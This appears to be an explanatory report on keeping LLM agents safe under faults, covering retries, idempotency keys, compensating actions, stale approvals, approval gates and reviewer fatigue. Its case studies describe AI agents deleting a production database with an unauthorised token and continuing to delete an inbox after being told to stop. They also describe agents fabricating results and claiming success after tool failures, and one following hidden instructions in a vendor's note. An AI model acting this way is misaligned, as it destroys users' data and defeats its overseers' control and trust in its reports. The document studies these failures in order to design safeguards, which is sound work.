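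The researchers injected timeouts, delayed updates, partial writes and conflicts with other users at three rates. At the highest, 35% of calls timed out after the tool had received the request. One version of the agent followed an instruction to retry immediately. In the other, a wrapper around the tools first checked whether the intended change was already there. It also attached an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a server recognise a repeated request. Each figure comes from 25 runs:

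| Task and fault level | Completed, immediate retry | Completed, check first | Repeated an action, immediate retry | Repeated an action, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

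On the invoice task, agents that retried immediately nearly always completed the work but often wrote the same thing twice. The comparison somewhat favors the wrapper because the prompt told the other agent not to check.

A separate run on the customer task tested a third version that checked but never retried. This version completed about 80% of tasks and repeated actions in 20% of runs, compared with 72% and 28% for the version that checked and then retried. The difference may be chance, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from the check.

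### Requests that are still on their way

Recent models usually check whether an action went through before repeating it, even without a wrapper. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nine models on simulated services for billing, email, software deployment and similar work, and told them to carry out every action exactly once. When a write succeeded but its reply went missing, six frontier models repeated the write in only 0.5% of runs, while two weaker models repeated it in 18%.

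Checking worked much less well when the first request was only delayed. In these runs, the service carried out the request 90 seconds after the agent sent it. The agent timed out, looked for the change, found nothing and tried again, and then the original request went through as well. The same six models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate at 25%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached 68%.

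Li proves that an agent can't solve this by checking alone, because a slow request looks the same as a lost one until it arrives. An agent that always retries lost requests will therefore sometimes retry one that is only slow. Waiting helps if the maximum delay is known. But when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited up to an hour before checking got only 84% of runs right and took 50 minutes on average. When every write accepted an idempotency key, agents got 92% right in under a minute.

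The models duplicated fewer writes when they had no way to look up the result, because they usually asked a person instead. Across the whole study, agents that had duplicated a write still reported success 90% of the time.

### A rebooking that stops halfway

Suppose a customer wants to move from a Tuesday flight to a Thursday one. The agent cancels the Tuesday seat and requests a $300 refund, which is pending. It then tries to buy the Thursday seat for $340, but the call times out and the agent's process crashes.

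A naive restart gives a new agent the customer's original message and begins again. The cancellation tool reports that the Tuesday seat is already cancelled. If the agent stops there, the customer may have no seat at all. If it continues, it requests the refund again, and a permissive tool will pay $600 in total. The result of buying the Thursday seat again depends on what happened the first time:

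| First purchase | After the restart |
|---|---|
| Never happened | One seat, $340 charged |
| Completed, but the reply went missing | Two seats, $680 charged |
| Card charged, but no seat issued | One seat, $680 charged |

Agents also make mistakes like these when no faults are injected. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied recordings from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated shopping, payment and email apps. When the code failed after some of its writes had taken effect, the agent's recovery did harm in an estimated 25% of cases, plus or minus about nine percentage points.

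Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action. The others deleted the user's data, such as a shopping cart that existed before the run, or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Most of the recordings came from GPT-4-era models or gpt-oss-20b, so the rate for current frontier models could be quite different.

### Unique request identifiers

With an idempotency key, the airline stores the result of the first purchase under an identifier such as "rebooking 5127, Thursday seat". If the same key arrives again, the airline returns the stored result instead of selling another seat. This also works for slow requests, because whichever copy arrives second has no effect. In Li's tests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate.

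A key protects against repeating an action only if the agent reuses it on the retry. In a small pilot, Trofimov and Novikov had gpt-oss-20b continue 17 interrupted runs. It caused harm in six runs without keys and in five when the tools enforced them. Enforcement made little difference because the model tended to invent a new key for the same action. Recent models handle keys better, but Li still found a few that sent no key the first time or changed it on the retry.

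If the harness instead derives the key from the content of the call, identical calls share a key even when both are legitimate, as when a parent buys two tickets of the same type. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that such a key would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly it compared the calls. In 30 runs, it would also have matched writes that the task required. It is safer for the harness to create one key for each planned step and save it before the first attempt.

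The service also has to honour the key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that one checkout protocol requires a key on its ordinary web interface but accepts requests without one through its interface for agents' tool calls. Replaying a request that has no key could repeat both the payment and the order.

### Saved progress

Keys prevent repeated effects, but a restarted agent also needs a record of where to continue. The harness should keep a log outside the model's input and record each step there before sending the request and again after receiving the result. For the rebooking, the log would show a completed cancellation, a pending refund and a purchase with no result. The new agent could leave the first two steps alone and look up the purchase by its key.

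The weak point is a crash after the airline acts but before the harness records the result. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested this by replaying saved model outputs through systems with different safeguards, so the results concern the harness, not the models' judgement. The full system, which had keys, a log and a step that queried the target service about what had happened, repeated no actions in 200 crash and replay tests, while simpler systems repeated them in 117.

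Without the final step, the system still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. In the airline example, the airline wouldn't charge the customer twice, but the customer would have to wait to learn whether they have a seat.

The full system ran at about one seventh of the speed of the simplest one. It also depended on another service that can fail, the log, because it marked an action as complete only after saving evidence of it. When Xu injected faults into that step, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved.

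### Compensating actions

If the Thursday flight is full, retrying will not finish the rebooking. Databases usually handle failures by keeping a set of changes private until all of them succeed, but this can make other users wait a long time. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, so that other users' transactions can run between them. If the sequence does not complete, the system runs compensating transactions to amend what was done.

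Each step therefore needs an action that compensates for it, and these actions usually run in reverse order. For the rebooking, the harness would withdraw the pending refund and then restore the Tuesday seat.

But another customer may have bought that seat in the meantime, and the airline can't simply cancel that customer's ticket. Korth explains in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* that restoring old values isn't enough once another transaction has used the new ones. If the refund has already reached the bank, compensation also means charging the first customer's card again.

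A compensating action is also a consequential write, and the agent can get it wrong. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises *SagaLLM* (2025), an early use of sagas for LLM agents, for relying on a model to find the inputs for these actions. The harness can instead save those inputs when the original step runs. *Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate authorisation for each compensating action.

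Changing the order of the steps avoids much of this trouble. If the agent buys the Thursday seat first and cancels the Tuesday one only after confirmation, a failed purchase leaves the customer with their original booking. But the airline then has to allow two bookings for a short time, and the customer has to pay for the second before receiving the refund for the first.

### Answering from memory during an outage

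Models sometimes bypass a working solver. *KAIJU* (2026) warns that when a solver or search is down, the agent may also answer from its training data without saying so. For instance, if the airline's policy search fails, the agent could confidently quote last year's seven-day cancellation rule.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected nine kinds of tool fault into 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests. Their four agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Across 2,100 runs, the agents gave the correct answer 45.6% of the time. In 17.3% of runs, they stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact. The rate was lowest for DeepSeek-V4, at 5.5%.

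Agents made up results in 38% of runs where the tool returned only part of the data, compared with about 14% of runs with a network error. In one partial-data run, the tool returned half of the rows without an error, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue. The correct figure was $48,750.

An instruction never to invent values lowered the overall rate to 13.7% but didn't help with partial data. A stronger model, combined with code that compared the answer with the tool results, lowered it to 10.8% and raised correct answers to 56.3%. Even then, agents gave wrong results in 32% of runs with partial data, because the wrong total followed from the rows they had. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) reports a similar limit to retries. On the weakest agent tested, retrying raised success after timeouts from as little as 30% to 100%, but success with outdated data stayed at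 30% or 40%. If a tool returned the expected number of rows along with the data, the harness could detect that some were missing.

Refusing to answer from memory can also make an agent withhold what it got right. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes models that abandoned a correct answer because a search returned nothing. For a general question, the harness could allow the answer and label it unverified if the log contains no successful lookup. For a refund, it should make the agent report the outage and stop.

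### Approvals that outlast their reasons

Delays can also make an approval out of date. Suppose a supervisor approves a refund at 10:00 because the airline has cancelled the flight. The payment service is down until 11:00, and by then the airline has reinstated the flight. If the agent then pays the refund, the log will show a valid approval for a payment the supervisor might no longer want.

An outdated check of this kind set off the AWS outage. One program confirmed that its list of addresses was newer than the list in use. During a long delay that followed, a second program installed an even newer list. The first program then overwrote that with its own, now outdated list, and a clean-up routine deleted the outdated list, removing every address.

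Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested whether agents notice such changes. The prompt allowed a write only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each task, the researcher withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised write:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
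|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. The agent could not have seen many of the changes in the first column, so those failures are weak evidence about the models. The last column is better evidence, because a tool would have shown the change and only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used it.

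As with policy rules, it is safer for the service to check the approval and its conditions in the same database transaction as the write. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a company blocks a vendor after someone has approved the vendor's invoice, which cancels the approval. Checking this way blocked every unauthorised write in the study, as it must if the conditions are complete. The paper also limits each approval to one execution, so a retry can't use it twice.

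Someone still has to list the facts that each approval depends on. If the airline leaves out the flight's status, the outdated refund goes through. If it includes details that change constantly, such as the number of free seats, approvals will expire before agents can use them. The agent also has to recover from the refusal. In 42 of Santos-Grueiro's protected runs, the agent still had a permitted way forward, such as renewing an outdated condition. GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 30 of them and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16.

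## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

An approval gate is a point where the agent must wait for a person to approve an action. The harness or the service holds the action back, so it does not run if nobody answers.

Other ways of involving a person let the action run without waiting for an answer. A notification tells someone that the agent has acted or is about to. In a later review, someone reads the log. A stop button lets a person interrupt the agent if they notice a problem quickly enough. Even if an airline supervisor got an email about every refund, read the log on Fridays and had a stop button, the agent could still pay a forbidden refund.

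Telling the agent to ask first doesn't reliably prevent unapproved actions either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop.

### What an approval depends on

A gate is useful if the person behind it refuses the actions that should not run. Suppose the airline's agent asks a supervisor to approve a $300 refund for the uninsured economy ticket. Four things have to be true for the gate to work:

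- **The request arrives in time.** The supervisor has to see it before the money leaves, and the facts behind the approval must still hold when the refund runs.
- **It shows what matters.** "Refund $300 to this customer?" leaves out that the customer booked five days ago and has no insurance.
- **The supervisor knows enough to judge.** A new employee might see both facts and not know that they rule out a refund.
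- **Refusing doesn't cost the supervisor too much.** If every refusal means a ten-minute call with an angry customer, approving is the easy way out.

Software can guarantee that the action waits, but the rest depends on the design of the request and on the person's training and workload.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses (Aquino, 2026, *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*). The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. It hit a mismatched credential and tried to fix this by deleting a database storage volume hosted by Railway.

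The agent needed an access token for this and found one in an unrelated file. According to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. After a single call with the token, Railway deleted the volume, which held the live reservations.

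The deletion took nine seconds. Crane was watching at his computer but realised what had happened only when he started getting texts about systems going down, so being able to stop the run didn't help. The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands, but the rule it later quoted covered only git, a tool for managing code. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause, but clearly no step in the process required a person's approval.

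Crane first believed that the backups were gone too, and more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Railway then restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive reaching Crane. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard.

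Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API, which now schedules the deletion and lets the customer cancel it until then.

### Approval or an undo period?

Crane called for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. The text message is better, because an agent can type a name as easily as a person can. Crane also couldn't have used the name to tell which volume the agent meant, since the volumes in staging and production shared a name. A confirmation step would probably still have prevented this deletion, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything and Crane could have refused without knowing which volume it was.

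Another Railway customer had lost data eleven days earlier in a way that an approval gate might not have prevented. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes having two conflicting volumes and deleting the one that held the production data, through the same interface. This customer did want to delete a volume, and so might well have approved the request. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent. A 48-hour undo period would have covered both deletions.

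For deletions, an undo period therefore looks like the better main safeguard. It doesn't rely on anyone's judgment beforehand, and the agent doesn't have to wait. But someone has to notice the mistake in time, and the agent must not be able to shorten the period. A notification is much more useful when the recipient can still reverse the action. When a customer deleted a volume through the dashboard, Railway also sent an email with a link to restore it.

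Ordinary backups are less certain to undo the damage. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that Claude Opus 5, a newer model, mistook a production database for a test one in July 2026 and destroyed it. The backups saved only part of the data.

Even with an undo period, PocketOS's customers would have been without their records until someone restored the volume. No one can recall a confidential file once a stranger has read it, so approval matters most for irreversible actions like sharing one. A narrower token would have prevented the PocketOS deletion without an undo period or approval. Railway offered tokens limited to one project, but the one used here covered the whole account.

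### Every action or a whole plan

Requiring approval for every action is the most cautious arrangement, but a participant in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) said they would rather do the task themselves. The paper weighs the time spent reviewing each action against the time needed to find and redo faulty work if the user checks only at the end.

Suppose a task has 20 steps and each review takes 30 seconds, so reviewing every step takes 10 minutes. A single check at the end takes one minute, plus 15 minutes of repairs if anything went wrong. If each step has a 2% chance of error, the final check and any repairs take about 6 minutes on average. At 5%, they take nearly 11. More reliable agents therefore need fewer checks, but only for work the user can redo, so the calculation doesn't apply to actions such as deleting a database.

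Approving a whole plan takes one decision and lets the person see how the steps fit together. But the PocketOS agent improvised its deletion after something unexpected happened, so it would probably not have appeared in any plan. Plan approval protects against improvised actions only if the harness also blocks actions outside the plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, similarly recommends that limits stay in place when an agent changes its plan.

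### Sorting actions by reversibility and damage

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate with three stages. Some rules block dangerous actions outright, others approve low-risk actions automatically, and everything left goes to a person. The sorting depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. An airline might apply the idea like this:

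| | Little damage if wrong | Serious damage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Change a seat: run it | Delete a customer's profile: run it with an undo period and a notification |
| Hard to undo | Send a routine reminder: run it and log it | Pay a large refund to a new account: wait for approval |

A tool's name often isn't enough to sort an action. Deleting a volume is harmless in one environment and disastrous in another, though the calls look almost identical. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 sort tools into categories using only their names, descriptions and input formats. In a simulation that banned one type of action at a time, 14% of the tools that should have been blocked got through. Sending uncertain cases to a person lowered this to 11%. However, the share of harmless tools that triggered an unnecessary stop or request rose from 4% to 7%.

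The agent could also decide when to ask for approval itself. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested this with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on short scenarios involving tasks such as handling files, messages and purchases. When the models judged a proposed action, they chose to go ahead less often if it was made irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. But every model asked the user less often when it had to do the task with tools than when it only judged the action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

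Whether other people would see the result had little effect on the models, although users seem to care about it. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used an agent called OpenClaw for everyday tasks. They wanted to confirm actions that were irreversible and visible to others. They also regretted letting the agent act without a preview, even when they rated the result a success.

There may be no single right answer for the models to learn, because the three people who labelled Pochampally's 156 scenarios all agreed on only 79. But when Pochampally gave three of the models explicit rules, they made the right decision at least 97% of the time. Developers should therefore write down which actions need approval and have the harness enforce those rules.

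### Standing rules written by the user

Users could also set the rules themselves in advance. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The user's goals required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreaches, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

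One group approved or refused every action. In the second, a model approved some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five of the 18 actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
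|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaches blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group with its own rules blocked the fewest overreaches. After statistical adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved every action. The gap with model review was smaller and could be due to chance once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time in the last column includes writing the rules. The time saved compared with approving every action was also uncertain.

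Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. Of the 148 overreaches that ran in this group, people had approved 133 when the agent asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreaches and no necessary action, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants didn't know what would come up that day, so it was reasonable to leave decisions until later.

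Not all 133 approvals were mistakes. Yan counted an action as an overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, but some users may have welcomed the extra help. The agent asked 31 people in this group about calling the airport to confirm a flight, and all of them said yes. Excluding that action, the group still approved 61% of the overreaches it was asked about, compared with 32% for the people who approved every action.

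The experiment doesn't explain this difference. The rules affected which requests people saw, because anyone who chose "never" got no request to refuse. But that can't fully explain the difference, since more overreaches ran in this group even after counting everything the rules blocked. Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment ended, although the result was similar without them. No participant's real money or messages were at stake.

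Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well a gate works. Yan suggests that software could turn a user's repeated answers into narrower rules for the user to confirm, such as always allowing messages to one colleague.

### When each step looks harmless

An approval step that shows a person one action at a time can miss harm that comes from a sequence of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. The agent follows hidden instructions in a vendor's note and copies the full invoice rows into report.csv, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the email tool is permitted and the file name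 looks ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's rule that the auditor gets only the totals.

The researchers designed an approval request that shows the combined effect of the agent's actions. A recorder outside the agent logs every tool call, and a tracker records which files each new file was built from. The reviewer sees the user's original instruction, the exact action, and a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, with links to the logged events that support the statement. The software doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the instruction.

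They tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the call added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| User's instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
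| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 points could be due to chance. Stating it made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps. In those cases, the last two designs each led to 7 wrong approvals out of 30.

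Harmful requests are much rarer in real work. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, reviewers would approve five or six of the harmful ones with the short description and two or three with the fullest design. But with the fullest design, they would also refuse about 140 harmless actions instead of about 80, and spend roughly nine hours deciding instead of four and a half.

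Hossain and colleagues also used the tracker as an automatic gate for agents running on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. It blocked any action that broke the user's instruction or that it had too little evidence to judge. Harmful actions went through in 6 of 120 attacks on one agent and 7 of 120 on the other, down from 52 and 58, and each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. But when the tracker had information about only part of what had happened, the completion rate for legitimate tasks fell to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending those unclear cases to a person, with a note of what information is missing. The person would then review far fewer requests, and mostly ones that software can't decide.

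### The cost of waiting

Most of the delay in getting approval is usually the wait for someone to see the request. If an agent needs three approvals and a supervisor takes 20 minutes to notice each request, the waiting adds an hour to the task, even if each decision takes 30 seconds. An agent that requests approval just after the office closes may wait until morning. The harness can let the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, or collect several requests and send them together.

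Waiting for approval can also do harm. If the airline's agent spots someone booking flights with a stolen card, it should put the bookings on hold at once and tell a person afterwards, because a hold is easy to lift and the thief could book more tickets during any delay. The agent can wait for approval before cancelling the bookings.

For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, with the option to undo the action afterwards. If nobody responds, the action goes ahead when the countdown ends. That is fine for a seat change, but not for a large payment at two in the morning. A payment should wait for approval, and if no answer comes, the harness should pass the request to someone else or let it expire and tell the customer.

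## Why human reviewers approve harmful actions

People approve harmful actions for four main reasons. Suppose an airline supervisor has approved 60 correct refunds today, and the next request is to refund the uninsured economy ticket. The supervisor may click "approve" out of habit, or may trust the agent because it was right 60 times. The request may show only a name and an amount, so even a careful reader couldn't see the problem. Or the supervisor may have a queue of customers and no time to open the booking.

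These four causes can act together, but they need different remedies. For example, writing clearer requests doesn't help if the reviewer has stopped reading them, and giving reviewers more rest doesn't help if the request leaves out a fact they need.

### Alert fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals had this problem long before LLM agents existed. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software can warn of an allergy, a wrong dose or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can override the warning. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention caused by repeated warnings, and approval fatigue is the same loss caused by repeated requests for permission. AHRQ's *Alert Fatigue*, a guide from a US health agency, mentions primary care clinicians who received more than 100 alerts a day. The term "alert fatigue" comes from "alarm fatigue", which Pharmaceutical Press describes as a well-known problem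 in aviation, nuclear power and emergency care, where alarms can sound so often that workers stop responding.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these drug alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts, depending on the study. But where researchers also judged whether the overrides were medically justified, they found that between 29.4% and 100% were. Clinicians often had a good reason, such as that the patient had already taken the drug without trouble.

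*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled 496 overrides from the clinicians who overrode drug-interaction alerts most often. Even so, it judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The rest put patients at risk of harm such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue using the records of 112 clinicians in and around New York. One is overload, where people get too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, where people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it.

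The results fit overload better. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. But their response to six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. An earlier study cited in the paper did find a decline, with the response rate to alerts about clinical trials falling from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so the evidence on this point is mixed.

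Agents probably make overload worse. A drug alert appears only when something looks wrong with a prescription, but a coding agent may ask permission for nearly every command it runs.

### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them. That may be true, but the approval rate doesn't prove it, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

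Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful reviewer refuses nine of these and also refuses 21 harmless ones. An inattentive reviewer refuses 30 requests at random. On average, they approve:

| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests (990) | 969 | 960 |
| Harmful requests (10) | 1 | 10 |
| All requests (1,000) | 970 | 970 |

Both reviewers approve 97% of requests, but one approves a single harmful action and the other approves nearly all the harmful actions. Telling the reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were harmful.

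Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic suggests that they review plans more critically than individual permission prompts. This is plausible because a plan describes a whole approach, while a session can produce hundreds of prompts. But users also reject plans because they would prefer to do the job another way, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans.

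### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

In a controlled study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it didn't run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

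Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind "auto mode", a setting in which a model decides whether actions may run. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier had allowed.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

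Habit would produce that decline, but habit formed during the session explains only a small part of the result. Even early on, about 83% of testers approved the command. If all testers had approved it at that rate, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143. Some may have brought the habit from their normal work. The article also doesn't say whether the timing of the command was random, so the testers who saw it late may have differed in other ways.

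The set-up probably contributed too. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file was deleted, and they could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment mattered much. Developers may be more careful with their own code. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many dangerous commands developers catch in their own work.

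Anthropic also sells the product that scored higher in the comparison. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands each side refused, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because a model graded the harm and people who chose auto mode may have used the agent for different work.

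### Prompts that don't show the effect

Some approval prompts would mislead even an attentive reviewer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most described actual damage or leaks, and the rest described weaknesses that could cause them. Human review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. A few involved both.

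In one example, the user asked Codex to replace a single word in a file. The approval prompt showed a long line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for the result. Many users would struggle to tell whether such a line does anything else.

Short commands can be just as opaque. An approval prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. An ordinary build command can also run a script hidden in a third-party component, and the prompt wouldn't show that the script could read the user's private login key.

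The reports are public complaints and security disclosures, so they don't show how common each cause is in normal use. But the 80 cases without prompts fit Anthropic's usage figures. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Too many approval prompts can therefore lead users to turn them off.

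### Trust and time pressure

*Let the Agent Do It?*, the October 2026 study of software practitioners, asked 107 survey respondents how they handle permission requests and let them choose more than one answer. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped caring because the requests all seemed similar. The true level of inattention is probably higher than these self-reports suggest, because people may not notice how little they read.

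Nearly a third of respondents also said they oversee an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. A reliable agent does need less checking, but 60 correct refunds are weak evidence of how it will handle an unusual one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the danger as automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

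Trust and habit are hard to separate in practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code submitted by AI agents in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects didn't rise, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

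The researchers think habit is the best explanation. They found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience but hardly at all with the calendar date, which is evidence against a general improvement in the agents. However, the agents received updates during the period, and the study did not directly measure code quality. If the code improved, the reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on.

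The evidence on time pressure is thinner. One practitioner said that with three hours left to deliver, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another reason. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians with more patients were no less likely to accept alerts, but they counted patients per year, which is a crude measure of how rushed someone is at a given moment. None of these studies varied only the time available, so the size of the effect is unknown.

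### Asking less often

The simplest remedy for overload is to send people fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired and shows that sending more actions for approval can make an agent less safe. Its results come from calculations, not from tests with human reviewers.

Suppose 10 of an agent's 200 actions in a day are harmful, spread evenly through the day. Going by the testers' results, a reviewer would catch 17% of the harmful ones among the first 50 requests and 5% after that. A reviewer who checks all 200 actions would stop 0.8 harmful ones on average. If a filter sends only the 40 riskiest actions, including eight of the harmful ones, the reviewer would stop 1.4 on average. The filter helps even though two harmful actions run without review, but the reviewer still misses most of the harmful actions they see.

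Yan's experiment found no such benefit. In the group with model review, the model sent participants all seven overreaches but only three of the other 11 actions. Even with fewer requests, these participants blocked no more overreaches than the group that had to decide on every action. With only 18 actions, participants had little time to get tired, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen over a working day.

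Hospitals have also tried to reduce alerts, for example by ranking them by severity or by having software learn which ones a prescriber ignores. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that such measures were feasible in single-site studies. However, learning from past behaviour can make inattention permanent. If the airline supervisor has approved 60 refunds without reading them, the software could treat those clicks as a preference.

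### Showing what will change

Clearer approval requests have better experimental support. In the test by Hossain and colleagues, the most detailed requests more than halved the share of harmful actions that reviewers approved. But decisions took twice as long, so reviewers under time pressure would also need to receive fewer requests.

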